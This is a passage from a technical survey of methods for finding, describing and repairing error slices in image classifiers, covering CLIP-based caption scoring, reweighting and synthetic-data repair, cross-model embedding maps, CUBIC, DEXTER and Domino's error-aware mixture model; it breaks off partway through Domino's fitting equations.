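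Jain and colleagues then looked for faults that nobody had planted. On ImageNet, the directions corresponded to the colour of a red wolf's coat and, in photographs of tench, to whether a person was holding the fish. There were no labels for these properties, so they used the test images closest to each caption in CLIP's latent space as a stand-in for each slice. Accuracy was lower on images near the "hard" captions than near the "easy" ones.

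The captions found for a ResNet18 also separated easy images from hard ones for a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. This is useful for improving a dataset. It also means that a direction may describe what is difficult about the data rather than a peculiarity of the network being inspected.

The most practical finding came from CXR14, the X-ray collection in which the chest-drain fault was found. The network had to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Among patients without effusion, the SVM flagged X-rays that were darker and blurrier than the rest. Many were anterior-posterior (AP) images, in which the rays pass from front to back. The usual back-to-front view is clearer but requires a patient who can stand.

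AP images made up 38% of the X-rays without effusion, 55% of the network's false alarms and 60% of the images the SVM flagged. These figures imply that the network raised a false alarm on about 18% of the AP images and 9% of the others. The SVM was less reliable at identifying individual errors than at showing that AP images were overrepresented among them. It flagged 28% of the X-rays, although the network was wrong on 13%, so the network had classified more than half of the flagged images correctly.

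We still cannot tell what the network responds to. AP images are blurrier, tend to show sicker patients and often carry a printed marker such as "portable". Any of these could cause the false alarms, and the SVM's boundary would be much the same whichever one did.

### Why the network's own embedding did worse

CLIP's embedding is independent of the network under inspection, so Jain and colleagues also tried training the SVM on the network's own embedding. On CelebA, this SVM mostly reproduced the network's confidence, which they attribute to memorisation. The network fitted its training images almost perfectly, so it may have placed the few old women in the training set among the other old faces, but new photographs of old women elsewhere. The SVM also predicted that the network was right on every training image, so it could not be used to select any for special treatment.

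There is a simpler reason when the task has only two classes. The network's head is itself a linear classifier on the final embedding. If z is this embedding, the head calls an old face "young" exactly when

(w_young − w_old) · z > t

for some fixed threshold t. This is a flat boundary that perfectly separates the network's right answers from its wrong ones. It exists whether or not the errors share a concept, so finding it reveals nothing about why they occur.

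Embeddings from an Inception network trained on ImageNet did only slightly worse than CLIP's. This suggests that the benefit comes from using an embedding learned from other data, and that CLIP's training on language matters mainly for the captions.

Kim and colleagues recommend auditing with an embedding from a separate autoencoder, but their results only weakly support this. On a test set of 415 faces, the error rate after correction was 3.9% with the autoencoder, compared with 4.3% and 5.1% with the network's last two layers. These differences amount to about two and five faces. On their larger set, the autoencoder's corrected error rate was 4.9%, no better than the 4.9% and 4.5% from the network's own layers.

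### One direction per class

Jain and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that a class can have more than one fault. Suppose a network fails on old women and, separately, on old people photographed in the dark. If "woman" has the direction (−1, 0) and "in the dark" has the direction (0, −1), the SVM may learn the compromise w = (0.71, 0.71). Each caption alone would then score −0.71, while "a woman in the dark" would score −1. The method would identify the overlap of the two slices, although either condition is enough to cause errors.

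Some faults do not correspond to a single direction in the latent space. If a network fails on very dark and very bright photographs but not on those in between, the errors lie at both ends of a line, and no flat boundary can separate them from the rest. Domino can represent both cases because it looks for several clusters in the same latent space. Repeated audits, as in *Multiaccuracy*, also help with the first case, because the second audit searches for errors that remain after the first correction.

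### Repair with real images

Once an SVM can rank images by difficulty, the simplest repair is to collect more of the hard ones. Jain and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, setting aside 40% of the original training images as an extra pool. For each superclass, they added the 100 images from the pool with the most negative decision values and retrained the network. Accuracy on the reduced subclasses rose more than when they chose images at random or by the network's confidence.

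Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% for random images and 71.6% for those chosen by confidence. Two thirds of the gain therefore came just from having more data. The SVM mainly directed the improvement towards the subclasses that needed it.

If there are no extra images, the network can learn more from the hard ones it already has. Jain and colleagues doubled the weight of the flagged CelebA images in the training loss and compared this with doubling the weight of all old women and young men, using the true labels:

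| Group | Original network | Weights from the SVM | Weights from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| Overall | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

Repair guided by the SVM worked nearly as well as repair guided by the true labels, but neither helped much. After the repair, the network was still more than 30 points worse on old women than on old men. Even a perfect diagnosis would have left most of the fault in place, so the main problem was the repair method. The original network already made almost no errors on its training images, so there was probably little left to correct by giving some of them more weight.

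*GH-ESD* (2025) applies reweighting to an object detector. After identifying bicycles partly hidden by a person as an error slice, it finds matching training images and gives them more weight during further training.

### Repair with synthetic images

Image generators can also supply examples. For CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the SVM's caption for the hardest cats was "a photo of a white cat on the grass". Jain and colleagues gave such captions to Stable Diffusion, which produces images from text, generated 100 images per class, and retrained only the network's last layer. This raised accuracy on the real images closest to the hard captions more than retraining on images made from plain reference captions did. But overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%, compared with 78.4% for the plain captions.

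In one experiment, Jain and colleagues also generated images without captions, since some generators accept a CLIP embedding in place of text. They rotated the embedding of "a photo of a cat" a little towards −w and gave the result to the generator. The images showed white cats on grass, and the network did worse on them than on images made from the reference caption.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, Chegini and Feizi (2023) used ChatGPT and CLIP instead of the SVM. ChatGPT listed unusual backgrounds for each ImageNet class, such as a desert for a sea lion, and CLIP matched each of the network's errors to one of these backgrounds. They then generated images for the most frequent matches and retrained the last layer, giving the synthetic images half the weight of the real ones. They tested the repair on a second set of errors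 that they had not used to make it.

For a ResNet50, accuracy on this second set rose from 0% to 27.2%, compared with 10.7% when the prompts contained only the class name. The set contains only errors, so accuracy starts at 0% and no change to the network could lower it. The comparison with plain prompts is more informative and suggests that the backgrounds helped. The abstract reports an improvement of about 21%, but it ranged from 12.7% to 28.2% across the models with published results.

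After the repair, the network's accuracy on ordinary test images rose from 76.3% to 76.7%. If the repair fixed 27% of the errors on these images too, it corrected about 6.4% of all the test images. Since accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, roughly 6% of all the test images must have gone from right to wrong. The repair seems to have replaced one set of errors with another of nearly the same size, and Chegini and Feizi did not examine the new ones.

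A caption alone gives little control over a generated image. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a generator asked for a dark-skinned woman with red hair may draw a man with black hair. The method therefore extracts the outlines of a real training photograph and uses Stable Diffusion to redraw it with one or more attributes changed, such as the hair colour. A vision-language model then checks that the new attributes are present and that the original label still applies. About 70% to 80% of the images pass.

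Xu and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet classes. Adding 100 images raised a ResNet18's overall accuracy from 71.8% to 74.1%, compared with 73.3% for the best variant of an earlier method that used captions alone. Accuracy on pink objects, one of the targeted slices, rose from 69.9% to 74.8%. The number of rare slices with accuracy clearly below average dropped from 13 to 7 on this task, and from 10 to 4 on a CelebA task about lipstick.

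The slices were small, though. The percentages for pink objects represent 72 and then 77 correct answers out of 103. Xu and colleagues also measured the repair on the same images they had used to find the faults. A slice that looks bad partly through bad luck will tend to look better after any retraining, so some of the faults might have disappeared anyway.

A comparison of two hair colours is their best evidence that diagnosis matters. Red and yellow hair were both rare in the data, but one of the networks did badly only on yellow. Adding edited images with yellow hair raised accuracy on that slice by 5.1 points. Adding images with red hair lowered accuracy on red-haired people by 0.8 points, so rarity alone was a poor guide to which images to add.

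*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) also combines slice discovery with repair. It predicts error slices that do not appear in the validation data, which an SVM trained on known errors cannot do directly.

### When one repair worsens another fault

Most of these tests check whether the known fault is gone. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that a network may then rely on a different spurious correlation that nobody has thought to test. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) measured this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by planting two spurious correlations at once.

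Each image in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object beside it. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of city cars appear on a city street and 95% have a city object, such as a fire hydrant, next to them. Country cars have country backgrounds and objects, such as cows, equally often. A network can therefore do well by using either the background or the second object instead of the car.

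One standard repair resamples the training data so that the object no longer predicts the label. Li and colleagues report how far accuracy falls when each cue is unusual, which gives these accuracies:

| Test images | Standard training | Object corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in training | 97.6% | 93.1% | 71.1% |
| Unusual background | 82.2% | 32.9% | 66.4% |
| Unusual object | 86.6% | 95.6% | 70.8% |
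| Both unusual | 28.8% | 30.7% | 64.8% |

Correcting for the object stopped a cow beside a sedan from causing errors, but accuracy on cars with unusual backgrounds fell from 82.2% to 32.9%. Someone who had found only the object fault would have considered the repair a success. Correcting for both cues prevented this drop but greatly reduced overall accuracy, probably because the rarest combination made up only 0.25% of the images and a balanced sample has to leave out most of the other images.

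Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simplified model. Each feature has a strength

s = log[p / (1 − p)],

where p is how often the feature agrees with the label in training. The classifier adds the strengths of the features that point to the right answer and subtracts those that point to the wrong one. It is correct if the total is positive. A repaired feature drops out of the sum.

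Suppose the car's shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, which gives it a strength of 2.2, and the background and object each agree 95% of the time, which gives each a strength of 2.9. For a car with an unusual background, the object cancels out the misleading background, so the total is 2.2 − 2.9 + 2.9 = 2.2 and the classifier is right. Repairing the object removes its 2.9, so the total falls to 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7 and the classifier gets the car wrong.

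For a car with both cues unusual, the same repair raises the total from −3.6 to −0.7. Alavi proves that in this model the accuracy of the worst group never falls when we repair another feature, although the accuracy of other groups can. The UrbanCars figures fit this pattern, since accuracy rose slightly when both cues were unusual. Many studies report only the worst group's accuracy, so they would miss lower accuracy in other groups.

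The effect was milder in Alavi's test with photographs of birds, where both the background and a watermark were correlated with the type of bird. Replacing the backgrounds at random raised the accuracy of the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was unusual fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both features raised the accuracy of the worst group to 98.2%.

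Li and colleagues also propose repairing several faults together. They train a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, for example one for changed backgrounds and one for changed objects. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and weights the layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reached 94.6% accuracy with unusual backgrounds, 94.0% with unusual objects and 90.8% with both. The method requires a list of the faults in advance, which slice discovery is meant to provide.

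Alavi tried to automate the whole sequence. The system compares captions of the images a network gets wrong with captions of those it gets right most confidently, and a language model suggests possible faults based on the differences. The system then edits the suspected feature and keeps the hypothesis only if the edit changes the network's output more than an irrelevant edit of the same kind does. Unlike an SVM, this tests whether the network responds to the feature.

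The system correctly named the background and the watermark in the bird photographs. Retraining with exact edits, which were possible because the photographs were composites, raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.0%. With edits from an image generator, that accuracy reached only 78.9%. In the datasets Alavi could check, 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the automatic checks had actually changed the type of background. Edits that change the wrong thing can do more harm. When 5% of the background edits also swapped in the wrong kind of bird, the worst group's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

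## Can a vision-language model put a network's features into words?

Scoring captions along a failure direction uses CLIP's embeddings rather than those of the network being debugged. Describing that network's features in words requires connecting its latent space to CLIP's.

### Mapping one latent space onto another

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a very simple connection often works. They passed the same ImageNet photographs through a vision network and through CLIP's image encoder. If f(x) is the network's embedding of image x and g(x) is CLIP's, they looked for the matrix W and the vector b that minimise

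(1/n) Σᵢ ‖W f(xᵢ) + b − g(xᵢ)‖².

This least-squares regression estimates each number in CLIP's embedding as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's embedding, plus a constant (an affine map). Fitting the map takes no concept labels, and afterwards one can compare any mapped embedding with any phrase.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the map by picking the phrase closest to each mapped embedding. Networks trained on ImageNet without labels were right 85% of the time with 17 broad categories such as "insects" and "carnivores". Most networks did barely better than guessing on handwritten digits. The similarity scores reached an AUC of 0.8 for the attributes labelled in RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes.

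A good fit is weaker evidence about the network than it seems. Suppose a network's embedding records only the predicted class, not wheels or ears. The least-squares map then sends every truck to the average CLIP embedding of trucks. That average is presumably closer to "wheels" than to "ears", so the network would appear to represent wheels on every truck. The AUC of 0.8 does not rule this out, because the attributes in RIVAL10 correlate strongly with the classes. A linear classifier given only the true attributes identifies the class 94.5% of the time.

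The map can also lose a feature that the head uses, if that feature does not help to predict CLIP's embedding. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that one network may be able to use another's embeddings even though the two work differently. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits the same kind of map but translates only the features that drive the decision. This keeps unused features out of the description but cannot restore features the map loses.

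### Heatmaps of concepts

Hu and colleagues used such a map to debug a ResNet18 that classified 96.7% of RIVAL10's 5,000 test images correctly. CLIP classified 98.8% correctly by choosing between class names. The map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of the test images (an R² of 0.786).

They chose 18 concepts, wrote several captions for each and averaged the captions' embeddings. They then compared concepts in pairs. The predicate "metallic > ears" is true of an image if

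cos(W f(x) + b, metallic) > cos(W f(x) + b, ears),

where each word stands for its averaged embedding. The 18 concepts give a grid of 18 × 18 = 324 predicates. For trucks, Hu and colleagues listed six relevant concepts and twelve irrelevant ones, so 72 predicates compare a relevant concept with an irrelevant one and should hold.

A semantic heatmap colours each cell of the grid by the share of images in a group that satisfy the predicate. A differential heatmap shows the absolute difference between two such grids, such as those for correctly classified and misclassified trucks. It shows where the groups differ but not which has the higher value.

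Most of the relevant predicates usually held for the 474 trucks that the network classified correctly. The exceptions included "metallic > tail", "text > tail" and "text > horns". Hu and colleagues concluded that the network has trouble recognising text. But the choice of words may be the problem instead, since trucks have tail lights and tailgates, and CLIP may place "tail" close to many kinds of image. Computing the same heatmap from CLIP's own embeddings of the trucks would help to distinguish these explanations.

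### Is the fault in the encoder or the head?

The map also allows a test of where an error arises. Take an imaginary photograph of a truck that the ResNet18 labels "plane":

1. Give the photograph to CLIP. If CLIP does not answer "truck", the test cannot be used. Suppose it does.
2. Map the ResNet18's embedding of the photograph into CLIP's space and compare it with the ten class phrases.
3. Suppose the similarity is 0.21 for "truck", 0.24 for "plane" and lower for the rest. CLIP's classifier now answers "plane", so the network's embedding seems to lack what identifies a truck. This counts as an encoder error.
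4. If the two similarities were the other way round, the answer would still be "truck". The embedding would contain the necessary information and the head would have misused it, so this would count as a head error.

Both faults can occur on the same image, but Hu and colleagues count such cases as encoder errors because changing the encoder also requires updating the head.

The ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP classified 145 correctly. The test assigned 61 of these (42%) to the encoder and 84 (58%) to the head. To check the method, Hu and colleagues damaged the network by randomising some of its weights, so that they knew where the fault was:

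| Location of the damage | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 61 | 84 |
| Throughout the encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |

The test was right about most errors when the damage was in the head or spread throughout the encoder. But when the damage was in a single block of the encoder, it wrongly assigned 72% of the errors to the head. The single-block case is closer to what someone looking for an unknown local fault would face.

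Damaging the head leaves the embeddings unchanged. If Hu and colleagues kept the same map, the original network had correctly classified at least 40 of the 101 images counted as encoder errors in that row, using the same embeddings. The embeddings of those images were therefore adequate, so some of the original 61 encoder errors may also be failures of the map.

Only 22 of the 28 misclassified trucks were usable, of which 8 were encoder errors and 14 were head errors. Ten relevant predicates held less or more often for the encoder errors than for correctly classified trucks, with differences of 0.25 to 0.45, and eight of the ten involved wheels or text. Hu and colleagues infer that the network handles these concepts badly. But with only eight encoder errors, a difference of that size amounts to two to four trucks.

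They also note that the average difference over all predicates was larger for encoder errors (0.115) than for head errors (0.077), as one would expect if the encoder were at fault. Chance alone would produce much of this gap, because averages from 8 images vary about 1.3 times as much as averages from 14, and the ratio of the two differences is 1.5. The test also counts an image as an encoder error when CLIP does not classify its mapped embedding as a truck, so truck concepts should be weaker in those images anyway.

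### Catching errors at run time

Hu and colleagues also used the heatmaps to monitor a network in use. For each class, they made one heatmap from correctly classified images and one from misclassified images, and marked the predicates that held at least 60% of the time. The monitor flags a new image if its true predicates overlap more with the heatmap from misclassified images than with the other.

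The paper's summary gives a detection accuracy of about 80% for both misclassifications and adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool the network. This is roughly fair for adversarial images. For four of the five kinds of attack, the average of the share of altered images caught and the share of unaltered images passed is about 74% to 84%. The fifth kind rarely fooled the network, and the monitor caught only 10% of the images it altered.

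The 80% detection rate for ordinary misclassifications applies only to trucks. The overall rate is 16.3%, with 95.1% of correct classifications passed. These numbers are puzzling because the detection rates for the ten classes range from 50% to 100% and cannot average 16.3%. The test used only about 41 misclassified images, or about four per class.

Even for trucks, the monitor would be hard to use, because it wrongly flagged 39% of the correct classifications. If 3.3% of the "truck" classifications were wrong, as in the test set as a whole, an operator would get about 14 false alarms for every error caught.

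### Erasing a concept to see whether it matters

A heatmap can show that a concept is weak in the misclassified images, but not that this caused the errors. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, tested this by changing the embeddings. They map an embedding into CLIP's space, erase one or more concepts, map the result back and run the head again. For one concept with a vector c of length 1, erasing it from an embedding z means subtracting the part of z that points along c:

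r = z − (z · c)c.

Their full method also tries to keep the strengths of the other concepts unchanged. It searches for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction, and the smallest sets that preserve the prediction when all the other concepts on the list are erased. For some correctly classified images of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. In most of the cases they studied, including misclassified trucks, ten or fewer explanations covered all the images.

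Such an intervention is better evidence than a heatmap, but erasing hundreds of concepts may leave an embedding unlike that of any real photograph. Some of the explanations also make little sense. When CLIP was the classifier, one of the five most widely shared explanations for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". Canizales and colleagues suggest that poor maps to CLIP's latent space may account for the less plausible explanations they found for another network, VGG19. Poor maps cannot easily explain why "sausage" appeared when CLIP was the classifier, since CLIP should need no map to its own latent space.

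### CUBIC: scoring a concept's pull on a classifier

One can avoid the map altogether if the classifier already works on CLIP's embeddings. Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues (2025), in *CUBIC*, study classifiers that consist of CLIP's frozen image encoder and a single trained linear layer. With two classes, this layer has a flat boundary whose normal n, scaled to length 1, points towards class 1. Let t(L) be the text embedding of a label that fits every image, such as "bird", and t(L, C) the embedding of that label together with a concept, such as "bird, forest". The score of concept C is

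n · (t(L, C) − t(L)) / ‖t(L, C) − t(L)‖.

A positive score means that adding the concept moves the phrase towards class 1, and a negative score means a move towards class 0. Jain and colleagues' caption score uses the same subtraction and scaling, but with the boundary of an SVM trained on the network's errors. CUBIC uses the classifier's own boundary, so it doesn't require examples of errors. It could detect a classifier's reliance on chest drains even if every patient with a collapsed lung in the data had one, provided CLIP could represent the drains.

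The concepts come from about 160,000 words and phrases in image captions. A language model then removes those that define the class, such as "spectacles" when the task is to detect glasses.

Méndez and colleagues planted correlations of varying strength in two datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, and checked how often CUBIC named the planted concept. Waterbirds contains images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. In CelebA, the researchers paired facial attributes. They compared CUBIC with B2T, which extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images.

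| Dataset | Method | Right on first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | B2T | 33.3% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds | CUBIC | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| CelebA | B2T | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| CelebA | CUBIC | 21.3% | 37.3% |

The Waterbirds percentages are consistent with a total of 24 cases, which would mean the methods differ by one case on the first guess and by two within the first five guesses. The CelebA results, from more than 4,000 datasets, clearly favour CUBIC, though its first guess was wrong almost four times out of five. When CUBIC was given a short list of candidates, its first guess was right in 31.1% of CelebA cases, compared with 27.2% for DrML, an earlier method that requires such a list.

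The score is more reliable for comparing classifiers than for assessing a single one. On Waterbirds, the scores for "water background" put the classifiers in almost the same order as their measured bias (a rank correlation of 0.99). But a score near zero doesn't mean that a concept has no influence. One classifier with a measured bias of −11.4, on a scale from −100 to 100, scored −0.002, while an almost unbiased one, at 2.1, scored 0.045.

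The highest scores could also arise by chance. On Waterbirds, "yellow forest" scored −0.190 and "presidential yacht" scored 0.164. If the 160,000 concepts pointed in random directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space, the largest score would be about 0.19. The results are credible because the top concepts are forests and stretches of water, which fit the known correlation. This check would not be possible if the fault were unknown.

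### DEXTER: finding words by generating images

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that produce high-scoring pictures for a chosen class, without using any dataset. It starts from a sentence such as "a picture of a ___". BERT, a language model, fills in the blank, Stable Diffusion draws the result and the classifier scores the picture. The program then adjusts a short list of numbers placed before the sentence, which steers BERT's choice of words, so that the next picture scores higher for that class. The networks themselves stay fixed.

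The signal from the classifier is weak by the time it has passed back through the image generator, so the program also trains BERT towards the word with the best average score so far. With several blanks, the classifier assigned 75% of the images generated from the resulting prompts to the intended class, compared with 12% without this extra step. Using the class name as the prompt achieved 65%. Most of the gain came from classes for which the classifier relied on spurious features.

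To find slices, Carnemolla and colleagues ran the search four times per class, each time excluding the words already found. For land birds it returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for water birds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". None of these words describes a bird. For blond hair in CelebA, where few blond people are men, it returned "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

They then used CLIP to compare each photograph with the averaged words for each class. A land bird closer to the water words than to the land words goes into the slice "land bird on water". Finally they retrained the classifier with a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group:

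| Training | Worst group, CelebA | Average, CelebA | Worst group, Waterbirds | Average, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.7% | 94.9% | 62.6% | 97.3% |
| Groups from true labels | 90.0% | 93.3% | 89.9% | 91.5% |
| Groups from B2T | 90.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Groups from DEXTER | 91.3% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 92.0% |

The words from DEXTER worked about as well as the true group labels, with a loss of three to five points of average accuracy. Finding the words requires no data, but sorting the photographs and retraining the classifier both require the labelled dataset, so the paper's description of the method as data-free applies only to the first step.

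DEXTER can also write a report by captioning 50 generated images and having a language model summarise the captions. Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on a classifier of age groups whose training data contained too many men in their twenties. The report suggested a "slight focus" on men, but also biases about skin tone and idealised facial features, which nobody had deliberately introduced. People rated the reports 4 out of 5 on average, but these ratings measure how convincing the reports are more than whether each suspected bias exists.

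### The gap between images and text

All these methods assume that a phrase and a picture of the same thing have comparable embeddings, but CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its latent space. This is known as the modality gap, and its cause is disputed. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) describes one account that attributes the gap to the random starting weights and the course of training, and another based on experiments that found the starting conditions were not responsible.

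The average gap does less harm to these methods than one might expect. If every text embedding is off by the same vector g, then for any image embedding z

z · (t₁ + g) − z · (t₂ + g) = z · (t₁ − t₂),

so the error cancels when one compares two phrases. CUBIC's subtraction removes it in the same way. The cancellation is only approximate once one scales the embeddings to equal length, as cosine similarity does. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) also points out that images and texts differ in how their embeddings spread out, not just in their averages, and subtraction does not correct for this.

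Closing the modality gap does not reliably help. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) moved the average image and text embeddings steadily closer on ten datasets, and accuracy eventually fell. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) also found inconsistent effects. In one of its examples, CLIP switches between "dog" and "frog" for the same photograph when the caption is reworded without changing its meaning. Averaging several captions per concept, as Hu and colleagues do, should reduce this sensitivity to wording.

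### What the translator gets wrong

CLIP cannot capture some descriptions, however they are worded. Moayeri and colleagues found that its text encoder often ignores negation, which matters when the fault concerns something missing, such as a purse without a buckle. According to *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), CLIP's training does little to teach it how words combine, because an unordered set of words can be enough to match a caption to its image. CLIP can also perform worse than the network it is supposed to interpret. In Moayeri and colleagues' tests, most of the mapped networks did better on colours than CLIP's own image encoder. When Hu and colleagues changed the brightness of their photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell to 14.8%, so it could not have served as a reference for faults linked to lighting.

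CLIP has spurious correlations of its own. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 vision-language models on CelebA and on UrbanCars, where both the background and a second object can mislead a model. The size of OpenAI's CLIP that Hu and colleagues used classified only 51.2% of its worst group in UrbanCars correctly. The size used for CUBIC classified 29.6% correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

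The encoder-or-head test therefore tends to leave out errors that come from biases the network and CLIP share. If both mistake a truck on a city street for a car, the test excludes the photograph because CLIP got it wrong.

Larger vision-language models are not necessarily fairer. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst group in UrbanCars. The amount of training data predicted worst-group performance better than model size did, and the quality of the data seems to have done so too. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to filtering, although the two sets of models also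 differed in design. The best single model, a version of SigLIP, reached 86.4% on the worst group in UrbanCars and 89.2% on the worst group in CelebA.

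## How does Domino find and name error slices?

Clustering can separate faults that a single boundary, such as the one Jain and colleagues fit, may merge. Domino clusters images jointly by their CLIP embeddings, true labels and predictions. It then uses CLIP's text encoder to describe the groups that contain the most errors. Two earlier methods, GEORGE and Spotlight, also searched for error slices in the latent space but did not describe them in words.

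### GEORGE and Spotlight

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE. A network's head computes its prediction from the embedding alone, so the network would be equally accurate on two subgroups of a class if their embeddings had the same distribution. If accuracy differs between the subgroups, their embeddings must be distributed at least somewhat differently, and clustering may be able to separate them.

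GEORGE takes the classifier's embeddings, reduces their dimensions with UMAP and clusters each class separately. It then trains a new classifier to minimise the loss on the cluster with the highest loss. In a task to recognise blond hair on CelebA, only 6% of the blond people were men. In every run, one cluster contained at least 88% of these men, but they made up as little as 14% of that cluster. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 40.3% to 53.7%. Sohoni and colleagues reached 89.3% when they used the true subgroup labels.

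The result improved greatly when they clustered embeddings from BiT, an image network trained on a very large set of photographs. Blond men then made up at least 93% of the matching cluster, and the worst subgroup's accuracy reached 87.3%. But on the other datasets, the classifier's own embeddings worked better than BiT's.

GEORGE groups images mainly by similarity and checks afterwards which groups have errors. Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced, searches for errors directly. It places a sphere in the classifier's latent space and gives image i the weight

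kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where xᵢ is the image's embedding, μ is the centre of the sphere and τ controls its size. The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at the edge. The algorithm starts with a sphere that covers the whole dataset, then moves and shrinks it to maximise the weighted average loss

Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the network's loss on image i. The weights must add up to at least a set minimum, usually 2% of the number of images, because otherwise the sphere could shrink to the single worst image. To find another slice, the algorithm reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and starts again.

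On a classifier of perceived gender, Spotlight found side views, young children, faces in shadow, black faces in poor light and Asian faces. On a sentiment classifier for product reviews, it found reviews in Spanish, which the English-trained model consistently classified as negative. Reading the reviews with the highest losses would not have revealed this problem, because almost all of them were mislabelled. d'Eon and colleagues also tested Spotlight on a question-answering model and a chest X-ray classifier, with more ambiguous results.

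Spotlight measures errors only by their loss, so it cannot distinguish false alarms from misses. Suppose a car detector assigns a 90% probability of "car" to a photograph of a tree and a 10% probability to a photograph of a car. The loss is −log 0.1 ≈ 2.3 in both cases. If the two embeddings are close together, Spotlight may put the false alarm and the miss in the same slice.

### Choosing the embedding

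Domino first embeds every image in a labelled validation set, using CLIP for ordinary photographs. It also needs the network's predictions, but not its weights or its own embeddings, so it can examine a model available only as an online service.

CLIP represents specialised images such as X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own vision-language encoders on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They did the same for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, using 6,254 recordings paired with neurologists' reports. A user needs either a suitable encoder or paired data to take this step.

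### A mixture model that includes the errors

The second step divides the images into groups. An ordinary Gaussian mixture model treats the embeddings as a set of overlapping clouds. Domino's version, the error-aware mixture model, adds the label and the prediction. It assumes that each example arises as follows:

1. Choose a slice j with probability πⱼ.
2. Draw the embedding z from a Gaussian distribution with mean mⱼ and covariance Vⱼ, which set the position and shape of the slice's cloud.
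3. Draw the true label y from pⱼ, a list with one probability for each class.
4. Draw the network's prediction ŷ from qⱼ, another such list.

A slice of cars that the detector usually misses might have pⱼ(car) = 0.95 and qⱼ(car) = 0.10. Almost everything in this slice is a car, but the detector rarely predicts "car". A slice of false alarms would have a low pⱼ(car) and a high qⱼ(car).

The model assumes that embedding, label and prediction are independent within each slice. Knowing that an image in a given slice shows a car should therefore not help us guess what the detector predicted. Across the whole dataset it does help, since a good detector usually recognizes cars. The model can account for this agreement only by having some slices in which both label and prediction are "car", and others in which both are "not a car". Errors fit neither kind, so they tend to end up in separate slices,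 sorted by type.

Fitting the model means choosing all the parameters to maximise

L = Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · N(zᵢ; mⱼ, Vⱼ) · pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ · qⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ,

where N is the Gaussian density. The outer sum runs over images and the inner one over slices. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. At γ = 0 they drop out and the formula describes an ordinary Gaussian mixture.

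### Fitting the model in rounds

The best parameters and the images' slice memberships depend on each other, so no formula gives the parameters directly. Domino instead uses expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure that alternates between estimating the memberships and updating the parameters.

In the expectation step, it holds the parameters fixed and computes each slice's share of each image:

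rᵢⱼ = πⱼ N(zᵢ; mⱼ, Vⱼ) pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ qⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ / Σₗ πₗ N(zᵢ; mₗ, Vₗ) pₗ(yᵢ)^γ qₗ(ŷᵢ)^γ.

The shares of an image add up to 1 across the slices. In the maximisation step, Domino holds the shares fixed and updates the parameters. For a dataset of n images, the new size, mean and prediction probabilities of slice j are

πⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢⱼ,

mⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ zᵢ / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ,

qⱼ(c) = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ 1[ŷᵢ = c] / Σᵢ rᵢⱼ,

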